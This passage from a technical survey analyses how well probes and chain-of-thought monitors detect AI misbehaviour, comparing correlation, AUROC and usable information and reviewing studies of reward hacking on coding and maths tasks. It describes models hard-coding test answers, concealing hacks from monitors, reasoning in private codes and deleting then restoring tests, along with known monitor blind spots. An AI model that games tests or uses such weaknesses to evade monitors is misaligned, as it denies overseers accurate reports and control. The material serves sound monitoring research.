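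For example, suppose two features of a model's activations, a and b, are each +1 or −1 half the time, independently, and the behaviour occurs exactly when they are equal. Neither feature correlates with the behaviour, so training a linear probe on enough data gives both a weight of zero. A probe that can multiply the features detects the behaviour perfectly. Adding the features would give a score of −2, 0 or 2, and the behaviour would occur at −2 and 2. As in the three-value example, the correlation would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5.

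Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations therefore measures what a weighted sum misses in the activations. It doesn't measure what correlation misses in a given score. Three studies have made this comparison:

| Study | Nonlinear probe | Gain over a linear probe on the original benchmark | Gain on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldfield and colleagues | Polynomial | 0.04 to 1.4 F1 points | 2.8 and 11.4 F1 points |
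| Bhandari and colleagues | Multilayer | 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC | −0.02 to 0.09 AUROC |
| Lee and colleagues | Multilayer | At most 0.002 AUROC in either direction | Not compared |

Oldfield and colleagues extend a linear probe into a polynomial one by adding terms for products of activations, first in pairs and eventually in fives. They trained the polynomial probe on activations from four models, using WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 prompts that includes many disguised harmful requests. On the test set, the linear probes had F1 scores between 83 and 88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A multilayer probe of similar size to the polynomial probe scored up to 1.2 points higher than the linear probe, but slightly lower on one model.

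These gains are small compared with the effect of changing the data. Every probe scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, which came from the training set. On ToxicChat, however, the polynomial probe caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe (82% against 79%) and flagged fewer harmless ones (8% against 12.5%), so its advantage can't come only from where the threshold fell. This test used one layer of one model.

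*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains. Three small models answered trivia questions, and the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probes had to detect whether that word was right. The researchers also tested the probes on two other question sets without retraining them. In five of six cases, the multilayer probe beat the linear method that had done best in validation. In the sixth, it lost by 0.10 to a linear method that compares average activations and had done badly in validation.

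The labels may favour nonlinear probes because each label depends on whether the answer's correctness and the added word match, which is the same pattern as a and b in the example above. If a model represented correctness and the added word separately, a linear probe would fail even though the model represented correctness linearly. The linear probes beat chance in most cases, so the models must also represent the match to some extent. The gap is still weaker evidence about how models represent correctness than it first appears.

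*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Lee and colleagues fed prepared correct and incorrect answers to three larger models and probed the activations at the last token. Logistic regression, a linear method, had an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs improved on it. Most of the signal was a difference in average activations between correct and incorrect answers, and removing the direction of that difference reduced detection to chance. Correlation with a yes/no label depends on a difference in averages, so a linear check would miss little in such a case.

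But the result may not apply to text that a model writes itself. In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues with 817 examples, a linear direction had an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared answers but 0.477, about chance, on the model's own answers. The directions for different datasets were also nearly at right angles to one another. Since a linear probe can work well on one dataset and fail on another, an evaluator who suspects that a probe is missing something should test it on new data before making it more complex.

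### The latest score and the history of scores

If a run has one label, earlier scores can help by averaging out noise. Suppose each score in a run separates cheating runs from honest ones by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging nine scores cuts its standard deviation to a third, so the separation grows to three standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 0.98. If the noise is the same at every step, averaging adds nothing. Earlier scores may also add little when the monitor rereads the whole run for each score.

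Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared a simple threshold with methods that model the score history. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time any step's score crosses the threshold. They set it with conformal risk control, a procedure that limits the average false alarm rate using labelled safe runs. With n safe runs, of which a share R would trigger an alarm, the threshold has to satisfy

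nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 99 safe runs, at most 4 may trigger an alarm if the target false-alarm rate is 5%, and none may if it is 1%. The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the labelled ones. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate below the target with high probability instead of on average.

The rival methods, called e-valuators, estimate at each step whether the scores so far look more like those of a failed run or a successful one. On maths problems, the e-valuator with a comparable guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter threshold. It caught more attacks in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, but the threshold methods did better on a dataset of single exchanges. The threshold methods also raised alarms earlier. On the maths problems, they did so after about half of the solution. The timing comparison slightly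 favours them because each method's average delay includes only the runs it caught, so catching extra, difficult cases late makes a method look slower.

The quality of the score mattered more. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a dedicated model's judgement of each step with the solver's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a target false alarm rate of 30%.

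Schirmer and colleagues' alarm depends on the most suspicious score so far, which is a summary of the history, and each score reflects all the text up to that step. Their result therefore does not show that the latest score alone is enough. They list ignoring patterns over time as a limitation.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a probe that read only the latest token of a model's reasoning. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, and its average AUROC for predicting harmful responses was 0.720. A probe that kept the strongest value so far of each internal feature reached 0.925, and one that averaged over all tokens reached 0.913.

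They then trained a second classifier on features of the score's path, such as its slope, its volatility and how long it stayed high. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the probe's own AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. It added little where the probe was already strong. On a test of harmful responses, for example, the five models with AUROCs above 0.92 gained between 0.005 and 0.020.

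Some of the largest gains overstate what history contributes. One probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307 on Aegis, a safety dataset, and the path classifier raised it to 0.802. Reversing the original score would have given 0.693, so the path classifier's gain over the information already in that score was about 0.11, rather than 0.50. But an evaluator would have needed some labelled Aegis examples to know to reverse the score, whereas this path classifier had trained only on another dataset.

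For mathematical errors, the path classifier added 0.063 on average when tested on a type of problem it hadn't trained on. It gave no gain for five of the seven models when moved between two maths datasets. Even within safety, history made little difference in some of the most important cases. When the reasoning and the final response disagreed about harm, both methods caught about 40% of cases at a 5% false alarm rate.

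The two studies suggest that using only the latest score can lose a lot of information, but keeping the highest score so far recovers most of it. More detailed histories seem most useful when the probe is weak. An evaluator can check this on held-out runs by adding the highest score so far and the recent trend to a simple predictor that uses only the latest score.

A final score can also miss earlier misconduct. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that controlling the risk visible in an agent's final answer doesn't control the risk from earlier steps unless the final score reflects those steps. For example, a coding agent could delete a failing test and later restore it, leaving files that look clean.

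The best way to summarise scores also depends on prompt length. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens each score 5 and all others average 0. The average score is 0.5 for a 200-token prompt but only 0.01 for a 10,000-token one. Google DeepMind's researchers found that existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Their MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking the highest-scoring token for each of several learned features.

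The maximum score, by contrast, rises with length even in harmless text. If each harmless token's score is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages 2.7 in 200 tokens and 3.9 in 10,000.

### Scores that track length, topic or wording

A monitor can look better than it is if its score tracks something that is only correlated with the behaviour. Suppose half of an agent's runs are long, and the agent cheats in 20% of the long runs and 2% of the short ones. A monitor that reports only whether a run is long has a correlation of 0.29 with cheating, the same as the excellent monitor at a 1% base rate. Its AUROC is 0.73 and its mutual information is 0.068 bits, or 14% of the label's uncertainty. But its score is the same for all runs of the same length, so among those runs it provides no information about which ones involved cheating.

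Mutual information does not prevent this error, and it also picks up accidental relations that correlation would miss. Nonlinear probes have the same problem, since they can learn more complicated shortcuts than linear ones.

Lee and colleagues checked for the simplest shortcut by predicting errors from answer length alone. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 on their three datasets, far below the probes, and removing the effect of length changed the probes' results by at most 0.003. Length doesn't explain their result, although other features of the prepared answers still could.

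Bhandari and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in conventional probes, which they trained to predict directly whether an answer was correct. On the original questions, these probes beat the ones trained on "True" and "False" labels for two of the three models. On new question sets, they did worse than the other probes in five of six cases. For Gemma-2-2b, for example, the conventional probe fell from 0.769 on the original questions to 0.541 on a set about obscure subjects, while the other probe fell from 0.759 to 0.653. The other probes couldn't use an answer's length and style to predict the label, because both words were added equally often. The pattern therefore suggests that the conventional probes relied on such cues, but it doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

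Labels can also create shortcuts. On the questions about obscure subjects, models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic marking counted these requests as errors. A probe could therefore score well partly by recognising them.

The prompt is especially likely to cause overstatement. In the earlier example, the prompt alone produced a correlation of 0.40 between flags and misbehaviour. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compares activation monitors with what an observer could learn without access to activations. A simple version of this comparison fits a baseline using only the task, the prompt and the run length, then measures how much the monitor improves on it.

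| Check | What it can miss or hide | Cheapest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and label | Strong detection of a rare behaviour; relations that both rise and fall | Report AUROC and plot the rate of the behaviour in each score band |
| AUROC | Scores that are extreme in both directions; poor detection at low false alarm rates | Use the same plot and report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate |
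| Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate | How many alarms are false when the behaviour is rare | Calculate the share of correct alarms at the expected base rate |
| F1 | Whether a change comes from the monitor, the threshold or the base rate | Report detection and false alarm rates separately |
| Legibility and coverage ratings | Whether the reasoning predicts behaviour | Test a monitor on labelled runs |
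| Linear probe | Combinations of activations that matter only together | Train a small nonlinear probe on the same activations and test both on new data |
| Latest score only | Earlier warning signs | Add the most suspicious score so far |
| Any measure on pooled runs | Scores that track length, topic or prompt wording | Compare with a baseline that uses only those features, and repeat the check within each task |

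## Information in a signal and information a monitor can use

Mutual information doesn't change when someone recodes a score reversibly, even if the recoding makes the score much less useful to a monitor. Suppose a score takes every whole number from 1 to 100 equally often, and an agent cheats exactly when the score is 100. The score provides the full 0.081 bits possible for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of steps, and a threshold of 100 catches all the cheating without false alarms. If someone then swaps the values 50 and 100, so that 50 marks cheating, the mutual information is still 0.081 bits, because anyone who knows about the swap can undo it. But if a monitor flags everything on one side of a threshold, its flags now provide at most 0.010 bits about cheating. Correlation falls from 0.17 to almost zero and AUROC from 1 to 0.495, so both reflect this loss.

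Encryption is an extreme case of a signal containing information that a monitor can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key using RSA, a standard method. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the message, so the plain and encrypted versions have the same mutual information with any label, but a reader with realistic computing power would get almost nothing from the encrypted version.

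### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal observer with a set V of predictors that the observer can actually use. Each predictor takes a score x and returns probabilities for the label, and the set must also allow the observer to ignore the score. The conditional entropy then becomes the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

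H_V(Y) is the same minimum without the score, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If the label is yes/no and V is a smaller set that can still predict the base rate, V-information lies between zero and the mutual information. The example of a score that is extreme in both directions shows how much the choice of V matters. The score can be −1, 0 or 1, and the agent cheats whenever it isn't 0.

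| Predictors allowed | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the score | 0 |
| One threshold, with one probability on each side | 0.252 |
| Two thresholds, with one probability in each band | 0.918 |

Logistic regression gets nothing because its predicted probability can only rise or only fall with the score, and here the best slope is zero.

Correlation turns out to be a kind of usable information too. Xu and colleagues take a set of predictors that each return a bell curve with variance ½, centred on a straight-line function of the score. In nats, the surprisal of y under a curve centred on μ is (y − μ)² plus a constant, so the best predictor is the one with the smallest squared error. Without the score, that error is Var(Y), the label's variance. With the score it is Var(Y)(1 − r²), so

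I_V(X→Y) = r² Var(Y)

Squared correlation therefore measures what an observer can use if it must fit a straight line and minimise squared error, which few monitors do. For the earlier monitor with bell-curve scores and a 1% base rate, the straight line explained only 8% of the label's variance. The true relation is exactly a logistic curve, so logistic regression could use all 0.051 bits of the score's information about the label.

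Computing something from a signal can't add information about the label, a rule called the data processing inequality, but it can add usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes it far more useful to a reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this isn't a contradiction, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to learned representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information about a label even if a limited predictor can use little of it. The previous section's comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes in effect measure usable information for two sets of predictors.

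Usable information also has a direction, because predicting the label from the score can be much easier than the reverse.

V-information is simpler to estimate than mutual information. An evaluator fits the best predictor in V and measures its average surprisal on new data. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, provided V isn't too complex. But the guarantee is weak for rare behaviours. With 10,000 cases, predicted probabilities no lower than 0.1% and 95% confidence, one term of their error bound alone is 0.38 nats, while a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases has only 0.056 nats of entropy. Actual errors are probably much smaller than the bound.

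### From the prompt to the behaviour

Anwar and colleagues analyse monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In their notation, X is the prompt and no longer the score, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and Y is the attribute that the monitor should detect, such as whether the code cheats its tests. The model writes Z after reading X, and O after reading both. The attribute depends only on X and O:

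X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y

The reasoning can therefore reveal something about the attribute only by revealing something about the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not apply to attributes of the model itself, such as whether it recognises that it is being tested.

Their bound on the gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning, √(2I), takes four steps:

1. The most accurate monitor picks the most probable label, so its accuracy is the average of the highest label probability. The gain is the average increase in that probability when the monitor also reads Z.
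2. The increase can't exceed the total absolute change in all the label probabilities.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total change is at most √(2D), where D is the relative entropy, in nats, between the probabilities with and without Z.
4. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, and the average of D is I(Y;Z|X). The gain is therefore at most √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

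The second step is looser than necessary by a factor of two. Probabilities sum to 1, so any increase in one comes with an equal decrease in the others, and the highest can rise by at most half the total change. The bound could be tightened to √(I/2).

Neither version of the bound is much use for a rare behaviour. Suppose the agent cheats in 1% of cases, and a monitor can tell exactly which ones from the reasoning but learns nothing about cheating from the prompt. The information is 0.056 nats, so the published bound allows a gain in accuracy of 0.33 and the tighter one a gain of 0.17. But always answering "no" is 99% accurate, so the gain can't exceed 0.01.

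The gain in accuracy can also be zero when the information is substantial. If the reasoning provided exactly the information in the flag from the 10,000-step table (0.028 nats), the published bound would allow a gain of 0.24. But even a flagged step is 60% likely to be honest, so the most accurate answer is "no" every time. Answering "yes" for each flagged step would lower accuracy to 98.6%. The flag is still very good for choosing which steps to check, so accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor for rare events.

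Anwar and colleagues also work out how much information a given accuracy requires. For a yes/no attribute and accuracy α, Fano's inequality gives

I(Y;Z|X) ≥ H(Y|X) − h(1 − α)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability e. For an evenly balanced attribute, 70% accuracy needs at least 0.12 bits, 90% needs 0.53 and 99% needs 0.92. This bound works better at low base rates. For a 1% behaviour that the prompt doesn't help predict, 99% accuracy needs no information at all, 99.5% needs at least 0.035 bits and 99.9% needs 0.069.

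### Shared information about the wrong thing

A chain of thought can be very informative about the output and useless for detecting cheating. Anwar and colleagues split the shared information into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first part is what the reasoning reveals about the attribute, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. The equation follows from using the chain rule to expand the information between Z and the pair (O,Y) in two ways. One of the resulting terms is zero because Z adds nothing about Y once the prompt and the output are known.

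For example, suppose a coding agent chooses between two algorithms at random and, independently, cheats half the time. Its reasoning names the algorithm but never mentions cheating. The reasoning and the output then share 1 bit of information, but that bit only identifies the algorithm, so it doesn't help a monitor detect cheating.

Shared information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for a gain in accuracy but not sufficient. If it is zero, both parts are zero. A task that a model can't solve without reasoning also gives only limited reassurance, because it guarantees that the reasoning and the output share information, but not that they share the information a monitor needs.

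### Information gap and elicitation error

The bound so far concerns an ideal monitor. Anwar and colleagues describe a practical one as doing two jobs: it predicts the output from the reasoning, then judges whether that output has the attribute. Errors in the first job make up the *information gap*, and errors in the second make up the *elicitation error*. Both are average relative entropies. The information gap compares the model's actual output probabilities with those the monitor expects. The elicitation error compares the correct judgement of an output with the monitor's judgement. The practical monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

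√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

If a model reasons in a private code, the information gap is large. A monitor that understands the reasoning perfectly but accepts a bad excuse for deleting a test has an elicitation error. A model used as its own monitor has no information gap, since its expectations about its own output are correct by definition, but it can still misjudge that output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the main problem for current models, which aren't good at encoded reasoning.

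The sum can be large even when a monitor works well. For example, a monitor that can't guess the agent's variable names has an information gap, but it doesn't need those names to detect cheating.

Limits on the monitor also explain why reading the reasoning can work better than reading the output, even though in this framework the output always has at least as much information about the attribute. A small monitor may easily understand a sentence about hard-coding two answers but miss the same trick in a long program, in which case the reasoning contains more usable information.

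### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tested whether training can keep reasoning informative. They gave 7-billion-parameter Qwen models three tasks that allowed cheating. In MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the model saw two tests but not a third, so it could hard-code the two visible answers. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and could pass by writing a trivial statement that compiled.

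One group of runs earned reward only for passing the visible check. A second group also earned reward when a monitor reading the reasoning detected no cheating. A third group earned both rewards plus one for the mutual information between reasoning and output, estimated from 16 chains of thought per prompt. The last column below gives the accuracy a monitor would get by always choosing the more common answer, calculated from the cheating rate.

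| Task and reward | Information estimate (nats) | Cheating rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task only | 0.002 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP, task and monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| MBPP, all three | 0.030 | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| BigMath, task only | −0.116 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| BigMath, task and monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
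| BigMath, all three | 0.069 | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean, task only | 0.019 | 85.1% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Lean, task and monitor | 0.023 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean, all three | 0.059 | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.3% |

The strongest result is that the mutual information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks. Its effect on monitoring is harder to judge. In eight of the nine rows, always giving the same answer would have been more accurate than the monitor. On Lean without the mutual information reward, the monitor's accuracy is close to the share of runs that didn't cheat, as it would be if the monitor almost never raised an alarm. Much of the improvement in accuracy could therefore come from models cheating less.

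Anwar and colleagues also tracked the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy during training. With the task and monitor rewards, the rank correlation between them was 0.93 on MBPP and 0.87 on BigMath. Adding the mutual information reward lowered it to 0.35 and 0.04. On Lean it was weak throughout, between −0.42 and 0.33. The high values are weaker evidence than they look, because both series are smoothed and decline during training, and almost any two declining series correlate. Lean also provides a clear counterexample to a link between the estimate and accuracy. In an extra set of runs that rewarded reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict, the monitor's accuracy reached 80.8% with an information estimate of 0.018 nats. The runs with task and monitor rewards had a slightly higher estimate but only 0.8% accuracy.

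The negative estimates on BigMath probably mean that sampling and scoring didn't match exactly, because the estimator's average can't be negative if the researchers score each output with the same probabilities that the model used to write it. The estimates are therefore more reliable for direction than for amount.

In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model simple equations and rewarded it for solving them while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. They added the mutual information reward in five runs. The run with by far the highest information estimate produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't interpret. The estimate was based on the model's own probabilities, so it included information that only the model could decode, much like the swapped score at the start of this section. The model also failed to solve the equations in that run, which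 suggests that a model this small can't yet reason well in encoded text. Anwar and colleagues suggest using the monitor's probabilities instead, which would make the estimate a measure of usable information.

### Better reasoning or better behaviour

Mutual information can rise because a model behaves differently, even if its reasoning reveals no more about each act of cheating. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that sorts runs by whether the reasoning describes a hack and whether the code contains one. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information is zero. If half the runs contain a hack, it is 1 bit when the reasoning always matches the code, and also when the reasoning always describes the opposite of what the code does.

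Suppose most runs start as concealed hacks. Training can make the model admit its hacks, which the paper calls *revelation*, or make it write honest code instead, which the paper calls *replacement*. Either can increase the mutual information. The numbers below are invented. In both rows, the reasoning reveals one hack in ten and never describes a hack in an honest run.

| | Concealed hacks | Open hacks | Honest runs | Mutual information (bits) |
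|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% | 0.007 |
| After replacement | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.034 |

The information is nearly five times as high, even though a monitor still catches 10% of hacks with no false alarms. An open admission adds a lot of information when few runs are hacks, but little when almost all of them are.

The paper tested both explanations on MBPP, starting from a model that had learned to hide its hacks. Mutual information was the only reward in training, with most weight on the least informative reasoning. A penalty discouraged the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which makes it harder to invent a private code. The cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

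When given the trained model's reasoning, the original model wrote correct code for 47.6% of tasks, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The trained model did so for 48.2%. This supports replacement, because the improvement in behaviour came almost entirely from different reasoning, which the original model could already turn into correct code.

But the trained model's reasoning also revealed more of its hacks. The share of hacks the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Easier prompts or new types of hack don't explain the increase, because it persisted among prompts where both the original and trained models cheated and among hacks of the original model's usual type. In one example, the original model gave the formula for converting degrees to radians in its reasoning, but its code only returned the answers for the two visible tests.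 The trained model said in its reasoning that its code would handle just those two cases.

SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, provides cleaner evidence because the share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 21.9% before training to 22.8% after. The balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) of a text monitor reading part of the reasoning rose from 64.5% to 69.8%, and that of a linear probe rose from 68.5% to 73.6%. A change in the base rate can't explain these modest gains.

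*Monitorability Is Trainable* also shows how far the estimate can be from the full mutual information. On 50 science questions, the researchers replaced the reasoning with the final answer, which contains all the information about the answer. The trained model's score reached only 56% of the maximum, even though the model was reading its own answer. When they put the answer after reasoning from an unrelated question, the score was negative.

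### Transcripts, activations and translations

Probes and other tools that read a model's internal state seem to have access to more than a transcript contains. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, works out when this is true. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Write T for the transcript so far, h for an activation and Z for its English description. The monitored model computes h from T, and the description depends only on h. For any fact Y that the transcript settles, such as what the user asked for, the data processing inequality gives

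I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T) = H(Y)

Activations can therefore provide extra information only about facts that the transcript doesn't settle. Someone who knew the model's weights could, in principle, compute every activation from the transcript and would learn nothing new from reading them. For anyone else, activations also contain information about the weights, such as a tendency the model acquired in fine-tuning. The inequality limits Shannon information but not the information a monitor can use, so a probe that needs little compute can still beat a text monitor on facts that are in the transcript.

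Developers check these autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations, but Denamganaï proves that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful descriptions. If the describing model swapped the words "agreed" and "refused" throughout, and the reconstructing model swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake refusal for agreement and vice versa.

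He then measured how much monitors could get from each source, using about 95 conversations for each of two models. Each monitor had to pick out a true statement about a conversation from among up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims altered. He scored each monitor by its improvement over its own result with evidence from the wrong conversation, with 100% meaning a perfect ranking. A language model scored between 92% and 100% when it read the transcript, but only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when it read the descriptions.

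The translation may not be the only weak point, because monitors that read the activation directly scored no more than about 30%. Some of the detail may be absent from a single activation near the end of a conversation, or hard to extract from it. A second test better separates what the activation contains from what the descriptions convey. Denamganaï ran a model with and without a hint in the prompt to check whether the hint had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of the information.

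### What a single threshold can use

Denamganaï ranks statements separately within each conversation, which in effect allows a different threshold for each one. A deployed monitor usually applies one threshold to all conversations. Suppose honest steps score 1 and cheating steps score 2 on an easy task, while honest steps score 3 and cheating steps score 4 on a hard task. The AUROC is 1 within each task but only 0.75 when the tasks are pooled in equal numbers. No single threshold catches all the cheating without false alarms, even though someone who knows the task could identify every case from the score.

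Mutual information counts everything in the score, so it can overstate how much a monitor with one threshold can use, while correlation can understate it or be wrong altogether. The table below compares the two measures on four scores, with mutual information given as a share of the label's uncertainty.

| Score | Correlation | AUROC | All information in the score | Information one threshold can use |
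|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100, cheating at 100 | 0.17 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 100, cheating at 50 | −0.002 | 0.495 | 100% | 12% |
| −1, 0 or 1, cheating at both extremes | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 27% |
| Two bell curves, 1% base rate | 0.29 | 0.98 | 63% | 48% |

Mutual information is the same for the first three scores, although a threshold monitor would do very well with one of them and badly with the other two. Correlation reflects that difference but ranks the bell-curve score above the perfect one. AUROC ranks the four most sensibly for a threshold monitor, though it doesn't capture what a threshold can get from the score with two extremes.

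If the monitor will use one threshold, an evaluator can set that threshold on separate runs and measure the information in the resulting flag. This needs only a two-by-two table, so the estimate is much less noisy than one for the whole score. Comparing the two estimates shows how much a better decision rule could gain. For the bell-curve score, a better rule could raise the share from 48% to 63%.
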